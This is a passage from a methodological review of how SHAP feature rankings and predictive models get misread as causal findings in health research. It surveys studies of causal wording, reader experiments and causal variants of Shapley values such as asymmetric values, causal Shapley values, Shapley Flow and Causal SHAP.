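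The top feature was the percentage of reported cases that hospitals had isolated. Higher isolation rates went with fewer predicted cases, but Chen, He and colleagues warn against concluding that isolation reduced cases. They suspect reverse causation, in which severe outbreaks led officials to isolate more patients. That would make isolation rates higher in the worst-hit places, which is the opposite of the association found. A shortage of hospital beds would fit better, because it would lower the percentage of cases isolated where outbreaks were most severe.

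The association between higher isolation rates and lower incidence could also come from arithmetic, because the number of reported cases is the denominator of the isolation rate and the numerator of incidence. Suppose two villages of 5,000 people each send 8 patients to hospital, but one reports 8 cases and the other 16. Their isolation rates are 100% and 50%, and their incidences are 1.6 and 3.2 per 1,000, so isolation would appear to halve incidence even if it had no effect.

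The researchers sensibly repeated the analysis without this feature. The explained variation fell from 21% to 5%, and the density of construction sites moved into first place. It stayed first in 98 of 100 repeated runs, which they take as a sign of robustness. However, all the runs used the same 143 places and differed only in the forest's random numbers. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on luck in growing the trees, but a confounder would affect all 100 runs alike.

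Population density rose from sixth place to second when the researchers removed the isolation rate. This undermines one of the main conclusions, that the drivers of risk in dense cities have "shifted" from crowding to contact with places such as construction sites. Crowding's low rank came from a model whose top feature the researchers distrust.

Construction sites may well be a cause, since they collect standing water where mosquitoes breed. They could also be a proxy, because the study counted small projects such as lift installations and self-built houses, which may be common in neighbourhoods with other breeding places or more people outdoors.

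The researchers suggest that densities above 12.8 construction sites per square kilometre, where the smoothed SHAP curve crosses zero, could automatically trigger more inspections and clean-ups. But the crossing generally marks the density at which the feature's contribution is average, so it is not evidence of a threshold. In a linear model, for instance, marginal SHAP values cross zero at the feature's mean. If three villages have 0, 10 and 30 sites per square kilometre, the curve in that model crosses zero at 13.3, however dangerous or harmless the sites are. In the study, the crossing was not far above the median density of 10.

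The SHAP curve crossed zero in 97% of resampled datasets, mostly between 8.5 and 17.7 sites. This is unsurprising, because any steadily rising curve whose values average zero has to cross zero. If every village halved its number of sites, the crossing would fall too, and about as many villages would still be above a trigger set at that point.

Chen, He and colleagues say repeatedly that their associations are predictive, and that nobody should treat the thresholds as causal targets without further validation. Inspecting building sites for standing water is cheap and probably useful. But the inspection rule makes sense only if construction sites increase transmission, or at least mark the places where inspectors will find mosquitoes. The ranking tests neither possibility, but counting mosquito larvae at a sample of sites in areas above and below 12.8 sites per square kilometre would test the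 second.

### How typical these studies are

Close reading cannot show how often published studies make these mistakes. The asthma rule became famous because it was so striking, and critics have little to write about a paper that never draws causal conclusions from a predictive model. Examples chosen for close reading therefore tend to make the problem look more common than it is.

Classifying the papers is difficult too. Ruan and Chen, He and colleagues both deny making causal claims but recommend action that depends on one. A reader would classify their papers as causal from the policy advice, but not from the limitations. To estimate fairly how often papers make causal claims, several readers would need to apply the same definition of a causal claim to the same parts of each paper, using a sample selected by a fixed rule.

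## Causal wording: how common it is, how readers take it, and proposed rules

Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, estimated how often health papers imply causation. They sampled 1,170 observational articles published between 2010 and 2019, 65 from each of 18 leading medical and epidemiological journals. Two people read each abstract independently, and a third made the final rating after seeing theirs. The readers looked for the sentence that linked the exposure to the outcome and rated how strongly it implied a causal relationship. They also rated how much any recommendation to act depended on that relationship being causal.

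| Causal implication | Linking sentence (all abstracts) | Recommendation (the 400 abstracts that had one) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Weak | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Moderate | 33.2% | 42.8% |
| Strong | 18.7% | 33.0% |

About half of the linking sentences and three-quarters of the recommendations implied causation moderately or strongly. In abstracts with both, the recommendation implied more causation than the linking sentence in 44.5% of cases and less in 15.3%. Ruan's vaccine study, which states its limitations cautiously but gives confident advice, is therefore not unusual.

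A search for forbidden words would have missed nearly all of this, because "cause" was the main linking word in only 9 of the 1,170 abstracts. "Associate" was the main one in 46%, and 26 of 47 readers thought it carried at least some causal meaning. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in the 105 randomised trials that Haber and colleagues examined, even though causal wording would be justified there. They suspect that years of telling researchers to "just say association" have broadened what the word means.

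The percentages in the table are rough. Two independent readers gave the same rating only 35% of the time, compared with about 28% if they had rated at random in the table's proportions. The readers were also volunteers with an interest in causal inference, so a different group might have given different ratings.

Haber and colleagues included only papers with one main exposure and one outcome, which excludes the typical SHAP study with dozens of features. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the SHAP problem because it covers studies that confuse prediction with causation. It reports this confusion in 46 (26%) of 180 observational studies from January 2018 in leading journals across six medical fields.

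Of the 47 studies that aimed to predict, 14 (30%) interpreted their predictors causally. These 14 often picked out the predictors that people can change and suggested changing them. One study of a dementia risk score reported that a higher body mass index had "some protective effects". With only 47 studies, the true figure could be between about 19% and 44% from sampling error alone. One researcher did most of the classifying and asked a colleague about 15 of the studies.

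Readers also interpret predictive models causally. Ramspek and colleagues cite a survey of 435 people at a blood transfusion conference, in which 60% accepted a causal interpretation of a regression model whose variables had been chosen for their predictive value.

The rate can be much higher in a narrower field. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* reviewed 40 articles on the treatment of HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis and found prediction and causality confused in 80% of them. The review suggests that the top journals Ramspek and colleagues sampled may have stricter editors and reviewers.

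None of these figures is for SHAP studies. Komatsu (2026), in *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, writes that researchers often read important features as causes of disease, sometimes without noticing, but gives no count. The 30% from Ramspek and colleagues is the closest comparison, because it covers people who built a predictive model and then interpreted its inputs. It may be too low for SHAP studies if they tend to appear in less selective journals. Applying Haber's method to a random sample of SHAP papers could settle this.

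Causal wording can also vary within a paper and change when guidelines cite it. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed longitudinal studies that *The BMJ* published in 2018. According to *Watch your language*, a survey of veterinary research, 48% of those 60 studies used causal language throughout, 32% avoided it throughout and 20% were inconsistent. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cite. It found jumps or mismatches in the strength of causal wording in 27% of the guideline statements, and again in 35% of the recommendations based on those statements. A guideline may have other evidence for its stronger wording, so a jump is not always a mistake.

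The largest count comes from the social sciences. Calvin Isch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used language models to classify 194,631 articles with cross-sectional data, measured at one point in time. They found causal language in the titles or abstracts of 46% of the articles, according to their abstract as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). The annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. Haber and colleagues, however, saw no clear trend in health journals in the 2010s.

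### What readers take from the words

Isch and colleagues also ran an experiment, which the news site Silicon Canals describes. They recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each one of 28 real abstracts. One group read the original, with its causal wording, and another read a version rewritten in terms of associations. A third group read the original with a note explaining that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causation on its own. A fourth group received the note and feedback, labelled as coming from AI, about problems with the abstract's interpretation.

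All three changes made participants less likely to agree that the study provided causal evidence, though their answers stayed on the "agree" side of the scale. The participants then summarised the study in their own words, and the researchers counted how many summaries contained a causal claim. The researchers also gave the same texts to GPT-4.1, a language model.

| What the reader saw | Causal summaries by people | Causal summaries by GPT-4.1 |
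|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original and note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, note and feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Associational rewrite | 49.6% | 89.8% |

Among people, the reduction from the note alone was not statistically significant. Some apparently accepted that the study was weaker evidence of causation but described it causally anyway. The rewrite worked best, but half of its readers still made a causal claim that was not in the text.

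The researchers also measured beliefs about what would happen to the outcome if the exposure changed, which are the beliefs a health department would act on. None of the three changes had a detectable effect on these beliefs, possibly because the abstracts had little influence on them. A fifth group answered the question before and after reading an abstract, and their beliefs moved only slightly.

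The results for GPT-4.1 matter because people increasingly read research through AI summaries. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026) warns that language models often make findings sound more causal when asked to simplify research or explain its practical implications. In a follow-up with five models, asking for caution reduced the share of summaries with causal claims to an average of 5%. A carefully worded abstract therefore gives limited protection if readers ask for a plain-language summary, and authors can't control what readers ask for.

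Wording may matter less when people already have an opinion. Downs, Drummond Otten and Anglin (2026), in *Endorsement of Increased-Risk Claims About Tylenol and Autism*, asked 1,957 American adults about a supposed connection between autism and Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol. Each participant saw a claim that Tylenol "increases the risk" of autism, that it "causes" autism, or that there is "a mere link". The researchers expected the most agreement with "a mere link" and the least with "causes". Agreement was instead similar for all three, according to Busch (2026) in *Correlation or causation?*, a news article from Arizona State University.

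Agreement was 22% for the wording "increases the risk", and about 22% for "a mere link" and 18% for "causes" when calculated from the study's odds ratios. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 percentage points, so it cannot rule out a real difference of 4 points. College graduates seemed to distinguish between the wordings, with 21% agreeing that Tylenol increases the risk of autism and 13% that it causes autism. Among people without a degree, 24% agreed with each statement.

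Political party made a much larger difference. Among people who saw "increases the risk", 47% of Republicans agreed, compared with 7% of Democrats. About 90% of all participants had already heard the claim, so many of them were probably reporting an existing opinion rather than interpreting the exact words. Few people have an opinion about an unfamiliar blood marker in a SHAP ranking, so wording could matter more there.

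### Explanations of predictions, and a warning beside them

These experiments tested sentences about research findings. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested explanations of a model's predictions, which are closer to SHAP, in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group only answered questions about nine factors. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group received the prediction and an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

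This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would change the prediction. Some of the nine factors, such as an advanced degree, were plausible causes of a high salary. Others were irrelevant, such as the office plant, or were more likely effects of a high salary, such as renting a penthouse.

For each factor, participants first made a predictive judgment, rating from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more. They then made a causal one, rating whether Tom should acquire it in the hope of raising his salary. In the first experiment, with 93 people, adding the explanations to the prediction raised the causal ratings but not the predictive ones. People who had seen the explanations were more willing to recommend buying an office plant, although they did not think having one was a better sign of a high salary.

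In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants got a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher salaries does not necessarily cause them. Among people who saw explanations, the note lowered causal ratings to about the same level as among people who saw only the prediction. Each group had only about 45 people, so the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

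Neither experiment used SHAP values, which might mislead people less. "If Tom had owned an office plant" sounds like advice, while a SHAP value of −£900 for having no plant doesn't describe a change. But SHAP plots also use suggestive wording. The software labels the horizontal axis of its beeswarm plot "SHAP value (impact on model output)", and Haber's readers rated "impact" as more causal than "associate".

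Explanations can probably also change SHAP readers' beliefs about causes without changing their beliefs about prediction. If so, someone who understands that a SHAP ranking comes from a predictive model could still form the wrong causal belief. The effect is unlikely to be the same size, since the participants were members of the public thinking about salaries. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in less familiar subjects, where people have fewer beliefs of their own to weigh against an explanation.

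A note changed what people would recommend to Tom, but a similar note did not change beliefs about the effects of an exposure in the experiment by Isch and colleagues. One possible reason is that the explanations were the only argument for buying an office plant, so the note could undo their influence. The participants also saw the note again before the questions on each factor, while readers of a published paper get no such reminders.

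### Rules about words

Several proposals would change how authors describe a SHAP ranking. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, review models that predict gangrene of the gallbladder. In one study, SHAP ranked low blood potassium or sodium as important, and 88% of patients with gangrene had it, compared with 48% of the others. Wang and colleagues say researchers should call it a "model-associated predictor" and not a new risk factor discovered by AI, because it could reflect the severity of the disease, the treatment or the timing of the blood test.

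The recommended phrase is accurate, but authors are not required to use it. It also relies on "associated", a word that more than half of Haber's readers took to be at least slightly causal. The review's own title still uses the older wording, "advances in risk factor identification".

Carlin and Moreno-Betancur criticised the term "risk factor" as ambiguous. Ramspek and colleagues want to reserve it for causal research and use "predictor" or "prognostic factor" in prediction studies. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* found the term in 59 of 66 articles. Some authors used it for a known cause, such as sugary snacks in a study of tooth decay, and others for a target of intervention. Readers of a SHAP paper can't tell which meaning the authors intend unless the paper defines the term. "Driver" is less ambiguous because it is hard to read as anything but a cause. Dropping it is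 probably the easiest improvement.

The closest test of such substitutions is by Isch and colleagues, who removed causal phrasing from the whole abstract, so changing a single noun would probably have less effect.

A note beside the plot saying that it does not show causal effects has somewhat better support. In both experiments, a note changed at least one measure of causal belief, though neither experiment used a SHAP plot. The note may work better in the figure's caption, where readers see it as they look at the ranking, than in the limitations section, which may be several pages later. About a quarter of the papers that Haber and colleagues read in full already contained a disclaimer about causation, so disclaimers alone have not solved the problem.

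Komatsu asks authors to go beyond a disclaimer by writing "this pattern suggests the hypothesis that" and then describing the data, study design and criteria needed to test the hypothesis. This proposal is also untested, but authors could not comply with it just by swapping one word for another. Komatsu also wants them to check whether the same features stay important in resampled data and in other models. This check would expose rankings that depend on chance but would not detect confounding.

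Reporting guidelines seem to offer little help with this problem. TRIPOD+AI is the guideline for clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning. According to Komatsu, it focuses on developing and validating models and does not explicitly cover analyses meant to generate hypotheses. Ramspek and colleagues recommend the original TRIPOD for prediction studies and STROBE for observational studies of causes. Only 11 of the 180 studies they reviewed reported following any guideline, which is too few to show whether doing so prevents confusion.

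Some journals restrict causal language. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* reports that, when it was written, *JAMA* allowed causal language only in randomised trials and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not allow it in observational studies. Such rules do not fully work even at a journal devoted to description. According to Silicon Canals, Isch and colleagues found causal language in 12.9% of articles in the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*, which explicitly forbids causal claims. That is far below the overall 46%, but such a journal attracts descriptive papers, so the difference does not measure the effect of the ban.

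### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that whoever provides a SHAP plot should also state which interpretations are valid for that model. In its example, a doctor reads a dependence plot for age from a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and the value at age 53 is about zero. The doctor might conclude that similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age. The first conclusion can be wrong if the model's predictions vary sharply among similar patients, and the other two can be wrong if age interacts with other features.

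An invented model with two features shows how. Half of the patients have angina, which is chest pain during exercise. Between the ages of 43 and 53, the predicted risk rises from 10% to 24% for patients without angina but falls from 40% to 38% for patients with it. The average change is a rise of 6 points. In a model with two features, the change in the marginal SHAP value of age is halfway between the average change and the patient's own. For a patient with angina it is

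$$\Delta\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12\,\bigl(6+(-2)\bigr)=+2 .$$

The SHAP value of age rises by 2 points while the patient's predicted risk falls by 2, because the SHAP value of angina falls by 4. A dependence plot for age does not show the fall in angina's value.

The proposed card plots the SHAP values for age of people similar to the patient, such as the 50 most similar in the data, with a curve fitted through them. It also shows a band containing all the changes in prediction that result from changing each person's age in the model while keeping the other features fixed. If the band is narrow, the doctor can read the curve as a change in predicted risk. If it is wide, the card includes a note that the plot does not show how the prediction changes with age.

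A theorem supports this approach. Suppose that, for each of the $d$ features, the variance of its SHAP values among people in the region with the same feature value is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. A model without interactions can then reproduce the predictions in the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 10 features, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1. With 60 features the limit is 0.6, which is too large to be useful for a predicted probability. The guarantee may be weak for health surveys with many features, although the band can still be informative.

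Everything on the card concerns the model's predictions. The doctor in the example wants to know whether to trust the model, and a footnote mentions causal interpretation only as another common mistake. The half-and-half forest from the deprivation example has no interactions, so it would pass these checks perfectly even though it gives credit to a proxy.

A card for a population health paper would therefore need an extra line about causes. The theorems establish which statements about a model a card can truthfully include, but finding out whether its readers make fewer causal mistakes would take an experiment like Tešić and Hahn's.

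### Hernán's objection

Rules that only remove causal words can make a paper's research question less clear. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán objected to this practice in his 2018 article *The C-Word: Scientific Euphemisms Do Not Improve Causal Inference From Observational Data*. Ramspek and colleagues draw on it when they complain of vague terminology and a reluctance to tackle causal questions openly.

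Researchers who study income and mortality usually want to know whether higher incomes would help people live longer. Writing only about an "association" doesn't change that question, but it lets them avoid defending their answer. For example, if income affects mortality partly through smoking, adjusting for smoking is a mistake when the goal is to estimate income's total effect. Readers can't identify that mistake if the researchers never say what they want to estimate.

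The survey by Haber and colleagues suggests that many authors have an unstated causal aim. Of the papers they read in full, 80% discussed a theoretical causal relationship between the exposure and the outcome, and 69% mentioned confounding. Only 4% presented a formal causal model, such as a causal diagram. Haber and colleagues argue that ambiguous wording lets researchers imply causation without meeting the standards for a causal claim.

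Wording does influence readers. In the experiment by Isch and colleagues, removing causal phrases lowered the share of causal summaries from 71% to 50%. Journals therefore have some reason to restrict such phrases in reported findings when a study cannot support them, but this reason does not extend to stated aims. An author who writes "We aimed to estimate the effect of income on mortality" is not claiming that income has an effect, and readers learn which assumptions to check.

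Another reply is that some researchers have no causal aim. For example, a hospital may want to know which patients are likely to return within a month so that it can plan its beds. "Predictor" is then the right word, because there is no causal aim to hide.

A harder case is a SHAP study in which the researchers had a causal question but did only a predictive analysis. They may have put every available column into the model without choosing an exposure or considering confounders. Stating the causal aim would make the reporting more honest, but the SHAP ranking still would not answer the causal question. Ramspek and colleagues found a similar mismatch, in that 25 of 127 studies with a causal aim had chosen their adjustment variables by how well these predicted the outcome.

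Hernán's objection is persuasive for stating aims, and it is compatible with strict rules about stating results. It is still an argument rather than a tested claim, because none of these surveys or experiments tested whether authors who state a causal aim then do better analyses.

### One sentence rewritten for three aims

Suppose that an abstract says "SHAP identified low income as a key driver of mortality". The sentence makes a causal claim, credits it to a method that cannot establish causes, and gives no numbers. How to fix it depends on what the authors wanted to know. The figures in these versions are invented:

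| Aim | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Within ten years, 18% of people in the lowest fifth of incomes died, compared with 10% in the highest fifth." |
| Predictive | "Income ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value in a model of ten-year mortality, and removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.80." |
| Causal | "We aimed to estimate the effect of income on mortality. If age, education and earlier illness account for all the confounding, an extra $5,000 a year would lower ten-year mortality by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.8)." |

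The descriptive version does not need SHAP, or even a model. If people with low incomes are older on average, the authors could compare income groups at the same ages, and the result would still be descriptive.

The predictive version keeps SHAP and adds how much including income improves the predictions, which a ranking does not show. Readers are most likely to misread this version, because someone summarizing it can easily turn "ranked third" into "the third most important cause". The next sentence could say, "This ranking does not show whether raising incomes would reduce mortality."

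The causal version makes a stronger claim than the original sentence, but it is also clearer because it states the change in income, the size of the effect, the uncertainty and the main assumption. A critic could reply, for instance, that the survey measured earlier illness badly. This version leaves out SHAP because the estimate has to come from a separate analysis of income.

Authors who have a causal question but only a SHAP ranking could use Komatsu's wording alongside the predictive version: "This pattern suggests the hypothesis that higher incomes would reduce mortality, which a trial of cash payments could test."

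Authors should also check their recommendations. If the abstract still includes a recommendation that governments raise incomes to save lives, the causal claim remains even after the SHAP sentence is rewritten. The predictive result could support a different recommendation, such as testing the model in another region before using it to find people at high risk. The rest of the paper needs checking too. Isch and colleagues compared the abstracts and full texts of 100 articles, and 11 of the 25 with purely descriptive abstracts made a matching causal claim somewhere in the text.

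## Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Careful wording can make a SHAP ranking less misleading, but the ranking stays the same. Several methods instead change the values, by giving Shapley's formula information about which features cause which. The formula is an average over orders of revealing the features:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } j)-v(\text{features before } j)\bigr].$$

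Here $\pi$ is an order and $w(\pi)$ is its weight, which is the same for every order in ordinary SHAP. A method can change these weights, change how $v$ fills in the absent features, or replace the model's prediction inside $v$ with the outcome itself. Methods that keep the prediction explain the model, which may rely on a proxy.

The earlier mediator example shows how the methods differ. Deprivation $D$ affects weight $M$, with $M=D+\text{noise}$, and blood pressure equals $D+M$ plus noise. For a person with $D=1$ and $M=1$, a perfectly accurate model predicts 2 mm Hg above average. Marginal SHAP attributes 1 mm Hg to each feature, although deprivation's full effect is 2 mm Hg, half of it through weight.

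### Revealing causes before their effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the weights on the orders in which features are revealed. They use only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and they fill in absent features as conditional SHAP does. In the example, deprivation must come first. Revealing it raises the expected prediction from 0 to 2, because people with $D=1$ have an average weight of 1, so deprivation gets 2, its full effect. Revealing weight then adds nothing, so weight gets 0 even though losing weight would lower blood pressure.

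Users supply whatever causal relations they know. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and the ordinary calculation had attributed much of its contribution to those features.

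The result is a share of predictive accuracy, not an effect on income. A test on recordings of brain activity, where the features are ordered by time, shows this. Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each opening stretch of the signal, and each model's accuracy closely matched the running total of the asymmetric values over that stretch.

They also used the method to test for discrimination in simulated college admissions, this time revealing the applicant's department before gender. Gender's value was about zero when gender affected admission only through the choice of department, and clearly nonzero when men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. The test could fail if an unrecorded factor, such as ambition, affected both the choice of department and admission. Department would then be a collider, and gender could get a nonzero value even if the process was fair.

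Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the method's benefits, and they want an expert to check that information first. They see the need for this check as a responsibility that comes with the method's flexibility rather than a flaw.

Tom Heskes and colleagues raise another objection to asymmetric Shapley values in *Causal Shapley Values*. Suppose a model predicts 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise. When the prediction is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the user then declares that the first feature causes the second, with an effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, even though the model and the data haven't changed.

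### Setting features instead of observing them

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change how $v$ fills in the absent features:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Setting deprivation to 1 changes the expected weight, but setting weight to 1 leaves the expected deprivation at 0. If deprivation comes first, it adds 2 and weight adds nothing. If weight comes first, each adds 1. The averages are 1.5 for deprivation and 0.5 for weight. The method can also split deprivation's 1.5 into a direct part of 1 and an indirect part of 0.5, which is half of deprivation's effect through weight.

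Janzing and colleagues also used the do-operator but arrived at marginal SHAP, because they intervened on the numbers entered into the model. Here the intervention is on the person's characteristics, so the other features can change as a result.

Few researchers can draw a complete diagram, so Heskes and colleagues only require the user to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state why the features within each group are correlated. Setting one feature changes the others in its group if the features affect each other, but not if they are correlated because of a shared confounder. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) requires the same information.

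When every feature is in one group, the result is marginal SHAP if the user assumes that a confounder explains the correlations between features, and conditional SHAP if the user assumes that the features affect each other. Researchers who use ordinary SHAP to explain how real-world features produce a prediction are therefore already making a causal assumption, usually without stating it. The grouped version also makes a strong assumption, that hidden confounders may exist within a group but not between groups.

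Heskes and colleagues tested the method on an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals, with season placed before weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals on each day. Marginal SHAP explained the two predictions almost identically. The causal version also gave credit to season, reflecting that 13°C is warm for December. In a second test, with a neural network for dementia and mild cognitive impairment, the features were only weakly related and the causal values were close to the marginal ones. The true effects were unknown in both tests, so the results show that the explanations can differ but not that the causal ones are more accurate.

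### Putting the credit on arrows

Asymmetric Shapley values give weight no credit, and causal Shapley values split the credit between weight and deprivation. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this choice by assigning credit to the arrows of the diagram. An arrow passes its source's value to its target once it is added, and until then the target uses the source's value from a comparison person. The method adds the arrows in many orders that follow the diagram and averages the change in the prediction from adding each one.

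If the baseline is a person whose deprivation and weight are both 0, each of the three arrows in the example is worth 1: deprivation to the prediction, deprivation to weight, and weight to the prediction. The values of the arrows leaving each feature add up to 2 for deprivation and 1 for weight. The conditional values in the table are based on a variance of 1 for the noise in weight.

| Method | Deprivation | Weight |
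|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 2 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley Flow (arrows leaving the feature) | 2 | 1 |
| True effect of having 1 instead of 0 | 2 | 1 |

Shapley Flow matches the true effects here because the model is accurate and linear and the diagram is correct. When features interact, it still divides the credit between them. In the lung cancer model, smoking and asbestos exposure each have one arrow to the prediction. When a person with both exposures is compared with someone with neither, the arrow from smoking gets 14 percentage points, but smoking adds 20 points to the risk of someone exposed to asbestos.

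The user must supply a complete diagram and a way to calculate each feature from its causes. With linear models, Wang and colleagues found no error in the direct or indirect effects. But they calculated the correct answers from the same diagram that they gave the method, so their test checks the algorithm but not whether the diagram is correct.

They also applied it to an XGBoost model of survival among 9,932 Americans. For one 40-year-old, compared with a 35-year-old, conditional SHAP gave age a value of −0.26, as if being older protected this person. People with the same magnesium level were older than 40 on average, so learning this person's age after their magnesium level lowered the predicted risk. The asymmetric value, which follows the diagram, was +0.16. Marginal SHAP, which uses no diagram, also gave a positive value, +0.10.

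Wang and colleagues call their survey diagram an oversimplification, based on their "limited understanding" of the causes. They respond to the objection that nobody knows the full diagram by arguing that some causal relations in health are well established, that methods for learning diagrams are improving, and that existing explanation methods already make hidden causal assumptions. The last argument is the most convincing, because critics can at least dispute an arrow that someone has drawn, though the arrow may still be wrong.

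### COVID-19 in American counties

In *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA*, Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022) used causal Shapley values to study why some counties had more confirmed cases than others. They trained separate ensembles of XGBoost models on 13 county characteristics for each of three regions: a group of densely populated eastern states, the South and the West Coast. One set of models covered February to July 2020, and another covered July 2020 to January 2021.

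Their diagrams put the characteristics into ordered groups. The first diagram starts with the share of non-white residents, followed by senior citizens and employment, then income and type of work. Poverty, health insurance, chronic illness and inequality come next, and finally density, commuting and public transport. The second starts with employment and income and puts the non-white share after them. Employment is therefore an effect of a county's racial composition in one diagram and a cause of it in the other.

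In the first period, the non-white share ranked first in the East and the South under all three main diagrams, and was among the top two on the West Coast. Commuting time and density came next in the East. In the South and on the West Coast, counties with fewer senior citizens had more predicted cases. In the second period, when the virus had spread more evenly, the values were much smaller in the East and the South.

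Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of diagram is subjective. To check how much it mattered, they shuffled the groups of the first diagram into 20 random orders. The top three characteristics (non-white share, density and commuting time) hardly changed rank, which they take as evidence of robustness. This stability is also evidence that the diagram contributed little to those ranks. Most random orders must be wrong about what causes what, so a ranking that hardly changes across them comes mainly from the associations in the data.

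The diagrams also describe only how the characteristics affect one another. The relationship between a characteristic and the case rate comes from XGBoost's predictions, as in ordinary SHAP. The model omits a county's testing capacity and the date the virus arrived, either of which could affect confirmed cases and be related to the county's density or racial composition. Banerjee and colleagues say they did not address confounding "in any detail". They repeated the analysis assuming confounders within each group and got the same results, but this allows only for confounders between characteristics, not between a characteristic and COVID-19.

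They compared the results with a regression on four of the characteristics and found the agreement reasonable. In the East, however, density had a larger coefficient than the non-white share in the first period (0.161 and 0.096), although the non-white share had by far the largest causal Shapley value. They state in the summary that density was not causally connected to the spread on the West Coast, but in the regression it had a statistically significant positive association with the spread there in both periods. Even perfect agreement would only weakly support the causal Shapley values, because the regression could omit the same confounders.

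The word "causal" in the title is therefore justified only for the assumptions about how the characteristics are related. The findings about COVID-19 are still associations, which may well reflect real causes, such as crowded housing or jobs that people could not do from home. But the ranking does not identify those causes, and a health department cannot act on "non-white share" without knowing which causes it stands for.

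### Learning the diagram from data

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to remove the need for an expert. They use the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, or become independent once other variables are known. It then uses colliders to work out the direction of some of the remaining links. Data often cannot settle the direction of the others, because $X\to M\to Y$ and $X\leftarrow M\leftarrow Y$ imply the same independencies. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the effects under each diagram that fits, and the method uses their averages.

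Causal SHAP then fills in absent features using the learned diagram, much as causal Shapley values do. It also multiplies each feature's Shapley value by the feature's share of the total estimated effects on the outcome, and rescales the results to add up to the prediction. The final values therefore combine the model's behaviour with estimated effects on the outcome.

This multiplication can introduce an error where marginal SHAP had none. Suppose two independent, unconfounded causes contribute 3 and 1 to a person's prediction, and their estimated effects are also 3 and 1. Marginal SHAP correctly gives 3 and 1. Causal SHAP multiplies these by 0.75 and 0.25 to get 2.25 and 0.25, then rescales them to 3.6 and 0.4, which makes the first cause look nine times as important as the second instead of three times.

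Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which smoking and stress caused both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee had no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered the diagram, and Causal SHAP correctly gave coffee a value of zero. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee 1.95 and smoking 3.24. However, the simulated data included every variable in the diagram.

They also used data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, where the true diagram is unknown. For each method, they added features to a random forest from most to least important and measured how well the forest predicted. Causal SHAP had the highest average AUROC for irritable bowel syndrome, 0.859, but the other five methods ranged from 0.823 to only 0.0005 below Causal SHAP, and results varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 between runs. More importantly, the test measures how well the features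 predict, so a method could score well by ranking a good proxy first.

The PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. In the kidney disease simulation by Carriero and colleagues, the data left out diabetes, which caused both insulin prescriptions and kidney disease. Adjusting for the recorded variables would not make insulin and kidney disease independent, so the algorithm should keep a link between them. If it directed that link from insulin to kidney disease, insulin would be credited as a cause. Ng and colleagues plan to use an algorithm that allows for hidden variables. That algorithm could indicate that a link might come from a hidden cause, but it could not supply the missing diabetes records.

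### Why a large breakfast looks protective

In the examples so far, the outcome was an effect of the features. In diagnosis it is often a cause of them, which creates a problem that Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate with a blood test for diabetes. The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but did not. The glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+\text{noise},$$

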